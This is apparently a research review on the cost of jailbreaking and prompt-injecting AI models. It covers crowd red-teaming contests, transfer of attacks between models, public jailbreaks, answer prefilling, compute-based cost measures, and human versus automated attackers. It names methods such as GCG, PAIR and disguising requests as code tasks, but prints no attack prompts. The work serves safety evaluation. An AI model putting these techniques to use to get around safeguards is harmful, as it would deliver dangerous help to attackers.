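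Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of those succeeded, which is about one in 29, or 3.4%. The organisers report a success rate of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Every model failed in every type of scenario it faced. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they could plant instructions in material the agent would read, compared with 5.7% when they had to persuade it directly as its user.

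The organisers paid $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.77 per success, but the participants' labour was probably worth much more. If attempts averaged one minute, the crowd put in 30,000 hours, which is nearly half an hour per success, or about $10 of work at $20 an hour. The difference is unpaid work by people who enjoy the contest, or who hope to win a prize and don't. Prize rules also affect the price per success. This contest paid for the number of successes, for speed and for being first, while Nasr and colleagues, in a competition on AgentDojo, paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge.

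Gray Swan has since repeated the format in a three-week contest with a stricter test of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an injected instruction succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. The other nine scenarios required only one of these.

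| | Agent competition, spring 2025 | Prompt injection competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The two averages are close, but this is partly a coincidence, since the contests used different models and different definitions of success. Success rates also varied widely between models. In the later contest, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus in 13 of them.

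Throughout the contest, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The crowd didn't run out of ideas, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successful attacks on even the strongest model.

The records also suggest that participants discarded most of their failed attacks themselves, without a judge model. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for scoring, and they made only about one submission for every four attempts. About 13% of the submissions succeeded.

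The rules made attacks harder by giving participants only one turn, so they couldn't escalate, and by hiding which model they faced. But participants could see the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to find much of that out first, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

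The contest has become a regular event. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran more rounds in 2026 and has also launched a large public bounty on production agents.

### A few people find most of it

Participants in the prompt injection contest averaged 585 attempts and 19 successes each, but few can have been close to those averages. Dziemian and colleagues report that contributions followed a Pareto distribution, in which a small number of people account for a large share of the total. They conclude that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

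Persistence could explain part of this, because someone who makes ten times as many attempts at the same level of skill will have about ten times as many successes. The universal attacks are better evidence of a difference in insight. The researchers picked out five groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios, and in four of those groups a single person had written every attack. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, all versions of one template. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. For two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply around the time participants discovered such templates.

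The average of 31 attempts per success doesn't describe any particular participant. The person who wrote the largest template probably needed far fewer attempts for each success after the first, and a typical participant needed more. A developer who wants to know what a capable attacker needs should look at the best few participants, and the crowd is mainly a way of finding them.

### How far one person's discovery travels

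Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model in the contest to see how well they worked on other models. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 0% of the time.

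*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern earlier. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The researchers tested 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single query broke 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. Ten queries broke close to 100% for most models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. One attack template, with only the harmful task changed, worked on 58% of behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B, both now old models.

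An attack that breaks the best-defended model therefore often breaks most of the others too, while practice on an easy model may not help at all against a hard one. The transfer rates are probably somewhat too high, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to others during the contest. The organisers of the 2025 contest suspected something similar with OpenAI's o3, which joined late and may have looked weaker than it was, perhaps because participants already had attacks that had worked on other models.

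### Once a jailbreak is public

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed shared their discoveries freely on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. Even a professional red team started from strangers' posts. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than the strings generated by the GCG algorithm, despite the attention researchers have given GCG.

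FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, measured how much such sharing helps attackers. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). The model refused all of the researchers' direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attacks got it to answer nearly all of them.

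| Attack | Attacker's time | Requests answered | What the attacker must control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, unmodified | about 15 minutes | 100% | The user's message |
| Second jailbreak | about 45 minutes | 99.6% | The message and the system prompt |
| Third jailbreak | about 150 minutes | 99.6% | Both, and the opening of the answer |

The system prompt is the standing instruction an application gives the model. The first attack came from social media, where someone had posted it for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was the quickest of the three, needed the least access and had the highest success rate. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

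Struppek and colleagues say low-skill attackers could do this. That is plainly true of the public jailbreak, which requires only copying, but less clear for the other two, because a beginner might need much longer than 45 or 150 minutes to come up with them. Even so, sharing didn't save much time in this case. Finding a new jailbreak took less than an hour, which is within the range Inie's interviewees gave more than three years earlier. Sharing saves far more time when the original search is long.

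FAR.AI got a similar result in November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. About two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) that Moonshot launched the model with limits on its hacking ability. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly. When they wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The text didn't need adapting to the request, so each further use takes one query. The attack fits the finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, since the attacker supplies those tokens.

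### Patching

Providers can fix a jailbreak after people share it. During Inie's study, interviewees saw attacks stop working from one week to the next, and one was surprised that the classic form of prompt injection already seemed to fail on Anthropic's model. Private reports lead to fixes as well. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says its disclosures prompted OpenAI and Google to improve the safeguards of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models and publishes very few of them. After the prompt injection contest, it released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

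A patch raises the attacker's cost per answer by limiting how many times a jailbreak can be reused. The attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a person 150 minutes to find, which cost $250 at $100 an hour. That search would add $25 to the cost of each answer if the provider blocked the jailbreak after ten uses, but only 2.5 cents if it worked 10,000 times.

How long a patch works depends on what it fixes. One that blocks a particular text leaves the underlying strategy available, so anyone who understands the strategy can rewrite the text. For this reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. The researchers don't expect the process to end, and aim only to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

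A jailbreak also gets patched only if the provider makes the effort. DeepSeek released a new model that was still open to a jailbreak already circulating for the old one. DeepSeek could still fix the version it hosts, which Struppek and colleagues attacked, by adding a filter, for example, but it can't fix the copies that other people have downloaded. The same goes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that hosts the model can stop users from writing the start of its answers, but anyone who runs their own copy controls all the text the model reads, including the start of its answers.

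## How is the cost of an automated attack measured in compute?

Suppose an attacker has ten tries at the same harmful request on each of two models. One model complies on the first try and the other only on the tenth, but the attack success rate per request is 100% for both. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that success at a fixed number of queries doesn't show how much effort an attack takes.

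Some attacks use far more computation per query than others, so the number of queries per success doesn't fully measure their cost. Researchers who want to compare all attacks on one scale count the arithmetic operations each attack performs.

### From tokens to FLOPs

A language model with *N* parameters needs about 2 × *N* × *L* FLOPs to process *L* tokens, counting both the tokens it reads and those it writes. Researchers call this processing a forward pass. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Attacks that use gradients also need a backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOPs, or 4 × *N* × *L*.

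In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) add up the compute used by every model that helps produce the jailbreak. For an attack that doesn't use gradients, the total is 2 × (target parameters × target tokens + attacker parameters × attacker tokens + judge parameters × judge tokens), with tokens counted over the whole attack.

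The table below compares a full GCG search on a seven-billion-parameter model with a 20-query attack like PAIR, in which the target, attacker and judge are three models of that size. The figures are illustrative and were not measured.

| | GCG | Rewriting attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations or queries | 500 × 512 = 256,000 | 20 |
| Tokens per evaluation | 100 | 1,000 for each of three models |
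| FLOPs per evaluation | 1.4 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^13 |
| Total FLOPs | about 3.6 × 10^17 | about 8 × 10^14 |
| Time on one GPU at 2 × 10^14 FLOPs per second | about 30 minutes | about 4 seconds |

GCG's 500 backward passes would add less than 1% to its total compute. GCG makes 12,800 times as many queries as the rewriting attack but uses only about 430 times as much compute, because each of its queries is short and involves one model. In this example, comparing the attacks by query count overstates the difference in compute by a factor of about 30.

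If the GPU in this example rents for $2 an hour, the GCG search costs about a dollar and the rewriting attack costs a fraction of a cent.

### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from cryptography, where experts rate a system by how much effort it takes to break. They let an attack take up to ten steps on each harmful request. A judge model grades the target's answer after every step, and the attack stops at its first success. For each budget from one to ten steps, the researchers calculate the share of requests broken within that budget, which they call the risk, and the average FLOPs spent per request. Plotting risk against average FLOPs gives a risk-compute curve. The average includes requests that the attack never broke, so it avoids the flaw in PAIR's "queries per success".

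They summarise each curve in two ways:

- **Compute to 50% risk** is the average FLOPs per request at the smallest budget that breaks at least half of the requests. If the attack never breaks half, the value is infinite.
- **Average efficiency** is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per FLOP. The paper defines it as the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute reached. That formula would give an average risk with no FLOPs in its units, and the published values fit only if you divide by the compute a second time.

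The second measure, average efficiency, is useful for comparing attacks when the first is infinite. Against one model, neither GCG nor PAIR broke half of the requests, so the first measure was infinite for both, but PAIR's average efficiency was seven times GCG's.

The study covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Four were versions of Tulu 3 from successive stages of training: the base model, then the model after training on example answers, after training on comparisons between answers, and after reinforcement learning. Three were Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and three came from the newer Qwen3 family, including one with extra safety training (SafeRL). The attacks were GCG, PAIR and a template attack that picks at random from eight strategies in Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper. The researchers used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests,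 and repeated every test ten times.

The table gives the compute to 50% risk in trillions of FLOPs, with the success rate per request after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3, after example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after comparisons | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
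| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Same model with SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Accounting for compute changed the ranking of attacks on three of these models. PAIR got answers to more requests than the templates did on Tulu 3 after training on comparisons, the larger Qwen2.5 and the ordinary Qwen3. But the templates got answers to half of the requests with roughly half to two-thirds of PAIR's compute. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request might still choose PAIR, but templates would save compute for an attacker who would accept an answer to any of several requests.

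Under PAIR, whether SafeRL made Qwen3 harder to break also depended on the attacker's compute budget. The ordinary model was harder to break at low budgets, and the SafeRL version was harder at higher ones. Against GCG, the SafeRL version was easier to break at every budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that its safety training used prompts in ordinary language, which would not prepare it for GCG's strings. The compute required also depended on the topic. With the template attack, the SafeRL model took about five times as much compute to break on harassment as on cybercrime.

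Measuring compute added less to the comparison of training stages, because the success rates already showed that Tulu 3 was hardest to break after it had learned from example answers and that later training undid some of that resistance. On a second set of 100 requests, GCG's success rate was 58% against both of the later versions. The researchers note that the last version took about 11 trillion more FLOPs to reach 50% risk, but the margin of error on each version's figure was at least 20 trillion.

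GCG needs the target's weights, so the researchers also tuned strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. The strings worked on 15% of the HarmBench requests and 6% of the second set. The success rate soon levelled off as the researchers used more compute on the small model.

### What these FLOPs are paying for

Breaking the largest Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is much better protected against GCG but hardly better protected against templates. The 20-fold figure exaggerates the added protection against GCG, because a model with 14 times as many parameters takes 14 times as much compute to run. GCG would therefore have used much more compute on the larger model even if it had needed the same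 number of steps. The larger model did still resist GCG better, as the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

Boreiko and colleagues found a clearer case of compute rising without any gain in safety. They attacked Llama-2-7B behind each of two filters that block unnatural-looking text. The first looks up how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is, which takes almost no compute. The second runs a language model on the text. Their best attack, adapted to each filter, succeeded on 62% of requests in both cases. The median compute was 5.2 × 10^16 FLOPs against the first filter and 2.3 × 10^17 against the second, because the attacker had to run the language model filter on every candidate prompt. Judged by compute, the second system looks more than four times as hard to break, which Boreiko and colleagues call a false sense of robustness.

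The formula and average text lengths in *Risk Under Pressure* imply that the eight-billion-parameter judge uses about 99% of the compute in a template attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and about 90% on the largest. An attacker can save nearly all of this compute by reading the answers instead of using the judge.

The judge also made mistakes that affect the results. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR's goal was advice on downloading pirated files without getting caught. Its tenth prompt asked how to set up a torrent program to share open-source software efficiently. The model explained how, and the judge marked the answer as a successful attack. The judge was given only the rewritten prompt, not the original goal, so PAIR could score a success by drifting to a harmless question. PAIR's success rates in this study are therefore probably too high, and its compute to 50% risk too low.

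GCG, by contrast, ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 evaluations, which is 0.5% of the usual 256,000. "Not reached" in the table means only that ten steps weren't enough. Boreiko and colleagues gave GCG its full 500 steps, and it succeeded on an average of 28% of requests across ten models, compared with 13% for PAIR. The two studies used different models and judges, but the difference in budget is an obvious reason why their rankings of the attacks differ.

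The absolute compute figures in *Risk Under Pressure* may also be unreliable. The paper's formula and text lengths imply that one template attempt on the Tulu 3 base model takes at least 30 trillion FLOPs, but the paper reports that reaching 50% risk on that model takes only 9.2 trillion. The ratios between attacks should be more reliable, provided the same error affects all of them.

FLOPs are also an imperfect guide to time. The researchers report that a GCG run on 200 requests took three to ten GPU-hours, or about one to three minutes per request. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, the table entry with the most FLOPs would take under three seconds. Templates and PAIR took about 9 to 18 seconds per request. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, any of the three attacks would cost at most about ten cents per request.

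### Counting calls to the target instead

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects to using FLOPs as the only scale. Nobody outside the company can calculate the FLOPs of a closed model, because its size is secret. The total also combines kinds of computation that aren't interchangeable, since only calls to the target risk a rate limit, an abuse alert or a closed account. It therefore counts calls to the target and calls to the attacker's own model separately.

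Eight automated attacks could each make up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Their ranking also changed with the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree-search attack TAP had broken 60.5% of requests after five calls, while Best-of-N, which randomly alters the prompt and needs no attacker model, had broken 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had broken 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

An attack can also make few calls to the target but use a lot of the attacker's own compute. ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite the request and then hides it inside another task, succeeded on 98.7% of requests across five models with an average of 3.9 calls to the target. It needs so few calls because it rewrites each prompt repeatedly on the attacker's side. That suits an attacker who has GPUs and is worried about getting banned.

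Counting calls ignores their length, a problem that FLOPs were supposed to solve. The better unit depends on which resource the attacker is short of. If the attacker runs an open model on their own machine, calls carry no risk and compute is the only running cost. For a closed model, the attacker pays the provider by the token and could lose the account, so the target's FLOPs hardly matter.

The choice of unit doesn't seem to matter much when comparing the efficiency of different kinds of attack. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) compared four kinds by FLOPs and found that methods that rewrite prompts tended to be more efficient than those that optimise strings of tokens. They also fitted a curve in which success rises quickly at first and then levels off, so getting a model to comply with the last few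 requests takes far more compute than with the first few.

### How success grows with repeated tries

When an attack works by repeated sampling, its compute is proportional to the number of tries, so a formula relating success rate to tries also gives the compute needed for a higher success rate. For a single request, the chance that the model resists every try falls exponentially as tries increase. Averaged over a set of requests, that chance falls more slowly, because the attack succeeds early on the easy requests and the hard ones remain.

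Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe two patterns for the share of requests that are still unbroken after many tries:

- **Polynomial:** the share falls as *C* × *k*^(−*ν*). If *ν* is 0.5, for example, the attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the share, and then four times as many again to halve it once more.
- **Exponential:** the share falls as *C* × *k*^(−*ν*) × *e*^(−*μk*). If *μ* is 0.01, about 70 more tries are always enough to halve it.

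The polynomial pattern arises when some requests have a chance of getting a harmful answer per try that is arbitrarily close to zero. The exponential pattern arises when even the safest request has some minimum chance of getting one. Halder and colleagues found the polynomial pattern when they sampled models without a jailbreak. When they added a string from GCG or a similar attack, weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B switched to the exponential pattern, while a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed polynomial. If this holds in general, a good jailbreak raises the odds on each try and also makes further tries much more productive.

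In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) doubts that the exponential pattern is a property of the model. Any test uses a limited number of requests, and once the attack has succeeded on nearly all of them, the average depends on the single hardest one. The chance that a single request has survived always falls exponentially with the number of tries. Biroli made up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 requests, and the curve turned exponential at about the point where nearly all the requests had been broken. With smaller random subsets of the requests, the turn came earlier, as expected if this explanation is right. Before the turn, *ν* was not constant either, drifting from about 0.1 after two tries to above 2 after several hundred.

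This doesn't refute the practical finding. Biroli sampled random variations without a GCG string, and in any finite set of requests, a string that makes the hardest request easier to break would bring on the exponential phase sooner. But it means that the exponential pattern can't show that every possible request has a minimum chance of breaking, and that it's risky to extrapolate from a simple power law fitted to a small test.

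Better forecasts from small tests seem possible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) used 100 samples per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with 86% less error than a baseline method. Biroli's model, fitted to 100 variations, predicted results at 10,000 more accurately than that method did on two small Qwen models. Neither forecasting method applies to attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which use earlier tries to improve later ones.

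The forecasts also depend on which model judges the answers. On the same answers, one of Biroli's judge models flagged 4.4% as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. If every try has the same chance of success, those rates imply an average of 23 tries per success under the first judge and 333 under the second. Human checkers agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags, but with 79% of the second's.

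### A ready-made jailbreak costs zero FLOPs

All of these methods measure the compute an attacker uses to find a jailbreak. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would therefore count as a "zero-FLOPs attack". The target model still has to run once to answer, but the search uses no compute.

Their own best attack partly works this way. It tunes a short string by random search, but it starts from a hand-written template and a string prepared in advance. It succeeded on 89% of requests on average across the ten models, and it typically needed about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOPs on Llama-2-7B, roughly a tenth of the compute for the full GCG search in the earlier example. The FLOP count excludes any human effort or compute that went into writing the template and preparing the string.

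Boreiko and colleagues accept this gap because they expect developers to patch ready-made templates in newer models, which would make such attacks short-lived. That expectation can be checked against results from He and colleagues, who tried three published sets of templates on newer models, using each template once.

| Template set | Year published | Templates | Average success, five models | Success on gpt-oss-120b |
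| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepInception | 2023 | 8 | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| CipherChat | 2024 | 5 | 88.5% | 76.5% |
| CodeAttack | 2024 | 8 | 90.7% | 83.5% |

DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, failed completely on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 2025, which fits the prediction, but the other two sets don't fit it. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, beat the average of every automated attack in the study except ReNeLLM, with at most eight calls to the target. An automated judge graded these answers, so the true rates may be lower, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0% and 83.5%.

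The results in *Risk Under Pressure* are consistent with this. Its templates date from 2023, but they still worked on 83% of requests to the SafeRL version of Qwen3, a 2025 model with safety training designed to resist attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also vulnerable to an unmodified jailbreak posted for its predecessor. Some templates stop working, but enough still work that evaluations should include them. These tests were mostly on open models without filters, however, and a company that monitors its own service can patch faster.

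An attack's compute budget can leave out the compute used to invent it, even when a machine did the inventing. In one of the *Claudini* experiments, each final attack had a budget of 3 × 10^17 FLOPs. While developing the algorithm, the coding agent tested about 100 versions at 10^15 FLOPs each, which together used about a third of the compute of one final attack. A full count would also include the agent's own reasoning, but the agent was Claude, a closed model whose FLOPs outsiders can't calculate.

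FLOPs and call counts leave out the time a person spends inventing an attack, although a measure in dollars, such as the one FAR.AI uses, can include it. Suppose someone spends an afternoon working out a new template, and it succeeds on the first try against a seven-billion-parameter model. If the prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens, the attack is counted as 1.4 × 10^13 FLOPs, or less than a tenth of a second on the GPU in the earlier example.

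## When people and algorithms attack the same target, who does better?

Studies that compare people and algorithms on the same targets have produced conflicting results. Expert red-teamers beat six automated attacks by wide margins in 2024, and a crowd beat an evolutionary search in 2025. But in another 2025 study, people who automated their attacks solved more puzzles than people who worked by hand. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an attacker model it had trained succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The studies measured success differently, which explains much of the conflict.

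### Experts who could hold a conversation

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers from Scale AI with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with four defences. RR and CYGNET interfere with the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model to stay safe while researchers disturb its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. CYGNET is a closed model from Gray Swan, and the other three are open.

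The human red-teamers and the automated attacks used the same 240 HarmBench requests. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request. If that person got only part of the answer, a second red-teamer started from scratch. A reviewer checked each success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried the request. To count as a success, the answer then also had to be classified as harmful by GPT-4o.

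| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | All six automated attacks combined | Minutes per human success, as reported | Minutes per human success, counting failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 | about 42 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 | about 27 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 | about 17 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 | about 29 |

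People did better than the automated attacks against every defence. Against LAT, their success rate was 65 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. The reported times cover only successful attacks, and by that measure RR and DERTA look about equally hard to break. The last column adds half an hour for every request that the red-teamers failed to break. RR then takes about two and a half times as long as DERTA, and the defences rank in the same order by time as by success rate.

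CYGNET looked unbreakable in automated tests, yet people broke it more often than RR. This reversal matters to anyone who ranks defences by automated tests, but it is the weakest comparison in the study because Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks on CYGNET themselves. They took those results from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt. The three defences they did test both ways rank in the same order against people and algorithms, but the gaps between them differ. Automated attacks had similar success rates against RR and LAT, at 8.3% and 10.0%, but people found LAT much easier to break than RR.

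The biggest difference between the people and the algorithms was the form of their attacks. All six algorithms had to succeed with one prompt, while the people could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked, and 91.6% of their successes took more than one. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates over several turns, because its code wasn't available. The result may therefore show that conversations work better than single prompts, rather than that people are better attackers than algorithms.

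The people also learned as they went. One person attacking RR noticed that it reacted to particular terms and found ways around them. Another had trouble with CYGNET at first but found it much easier after working out which approaches worked. GCG and PAIR start from scratch on each request, though GCG had the advantage of access to the model's weights, which the people lacked.

Success rates don't account for cost. At $100 an hour, 42 minutes of human work on RR costs $70. If a PAIR run costs ten cents per request, its 5.4% success rate means each success costs less than $2. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request would still do better with human red-teamers, who were nearly ten times as likely to get it, but PAIR would suit an attacker who would accept any harmful answer. Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks,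 and that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

Their second experiment shows how much failed attempts can add to the cost. Red-teamers put 43 biosecurity questions to a model that had been trained to forget dangerous knowledge. They had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total. They beat all six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, and their successful attacks took an average of 20.5 minutes. But they succeeded on a smaller share of the questions than in any of the HarmBench tests, which means 22 at most. Dividing the full 240 hours by 22 gives nearly 11 hours per answer, or about $1,100. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, and an attacker with that experience might have needed less time.

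### Giving the machine a conversation too

Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI then built an automated attacker that could also hold a conversation. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, they got safety-trained models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 to help with red-teaming, then used them to attack other models. The attacker plans an approach with its earlier failures in context, talks to the target for a few turns and reviews the result. It gets up to ten of these cycles with a strategy of its own choice, then up to ten with each of eight strategies that human red-teamers wrote. A request that the target keeps refusing could take 90 conversations.

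Sonnet 3.7 got GPT-4o to answer 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, about the same success rate as human experts had under Li and colleagues' procedure. o3 did best against Claude Sonnet 3.5, a harder target, but succeeded on only 60.5% of requests, a lower rate than the best existing attack. None of the attacker models wrote a useful jailbreak in its first cycle, before seeing the target respond.

These results suggest that the single-prompt limit and weaker attacker models caused much of the gap in 2024, but they don't prove it, because the targets were different and two attackers that both score close to 100% may still differ a lot in skill. Kritz and colleagues also took most of the other automated attacks' success rates from earlier papers. They consider comparisons between their own attacker models more important than comparisons with people.

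### One search against a crowd

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an algorithm more directly, using 29 scenarios that each combined a model, a defence and a prompt injection goal. The people were taking part in a contest that drew more than 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The algorithm, an evolutionary search run on AgentDojo with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 of the 29, or 69%.

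The 100% is the success rate of the crowd as a whole. The formula for repeated attempts also works for groups, with *n* people in place of *k* attempts: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each person has a 2% chance of success in a given scenario, the chance that at least one member succeeds is 18% for a group of ten, 64% for a group of 50, and 98% for a group of 200. The group of 200 would have about a 60% chance of breaking all 29 scenarios.

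The crowd also seemed to need fewer queries per person than the search, with the best participant using as few as 50, but the crowd's total can be much higher. If 400 people send 50 queries each, they send 20,000 in total, 25 times the search's limit.

Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and one run of the search succeeded in 69%, more than either of the other two participants. The gap between the search and the best participant is about two scenarios and could easily be due to chance, so the search did about as well as a dedicated contestant.

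The search had only one run per scenario, so it might have done much better with restarts. If every run had an independent 69% chance of succeeding, three runs would break 97% of the scenarios. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios were probably much harder for the search than others.

Several other conditions differed, and they didn't all favour the same side:

- Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.
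- When the defence was a filter, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, so it could tell when it was getting closer.
- The contest awarded more points for shorter prompts, so people spent some of their queries on shortening attacks that already worked.
- People put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, while the search had the same limit in each.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that human attackers were still often more successful than automated ones. Their contest supports this when a crowd of people is compared with a single run of an automated search, but not when one person is compared with the same search. They also noticed no completely new strategy among the search's successful attacks.

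### People who automate their own attacks

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, used a larger set of records and came to the opposite conclusion. Their company, Dreadnode, runs a free site called Crucible, where people try to get past a language model's protections and recover a hidden string of text. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand.

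Automation here means that a participant ran a program to send the prompts, so the study compares people who used programs with people who didn't. Slightly more than half of the "automated" cases were hybrids, in which someone worked on the same puzzle by hand and with a program. The hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the purely automated cases succeeded 76.9% of the time.

Mulla and colleagues counted 6,627 cases in which a person tried a puzzle, and in 347 of them, or 5.2%, the person used automation. They describe the 5.2% in one place as the share of users who employed automation and in another as the share of attacks that did, but neither description seems to be right. The automated share of attempts must be much higher, because a single user made 37,698 attempts, or 17.6% of the total, and is very unlikely to have typed them all.

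People chose their own method, so the 22-point gap could reflect differences in the puzzles or in the people. The puzzles don't seem to explain it, because weighting each puzzle's manual success rate by how often people automated that puzzle gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the unweighted 47.6%.

A more likely explanation is a difference in the people, since someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle probably has more skill than the average visitor and cares more about solving it. The way Mulla and colleagues sorted the data adds to the problem. They labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual and any session with more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and two language models to sort the unclear cases. A visitor who tried twice and left therefore counts as a manual failure. Many visitors may have given up early, since half of all users made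 18 attempts or fewer across the whole site, and 41.1% never solved a puzzle.

Automation did help on puzzles that favored making many attempts. On two of the 30 puzzles, about half of the people who automated succeeded, and nobody succeeded by hand, although only about 20 people tried that way. In one of the two, a chatbot guarded a database table, and an automated session got the hidden text on its 614th attempt, after trying variations on database commands. In a different puzzle, someone working by hand got the text in only 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game.

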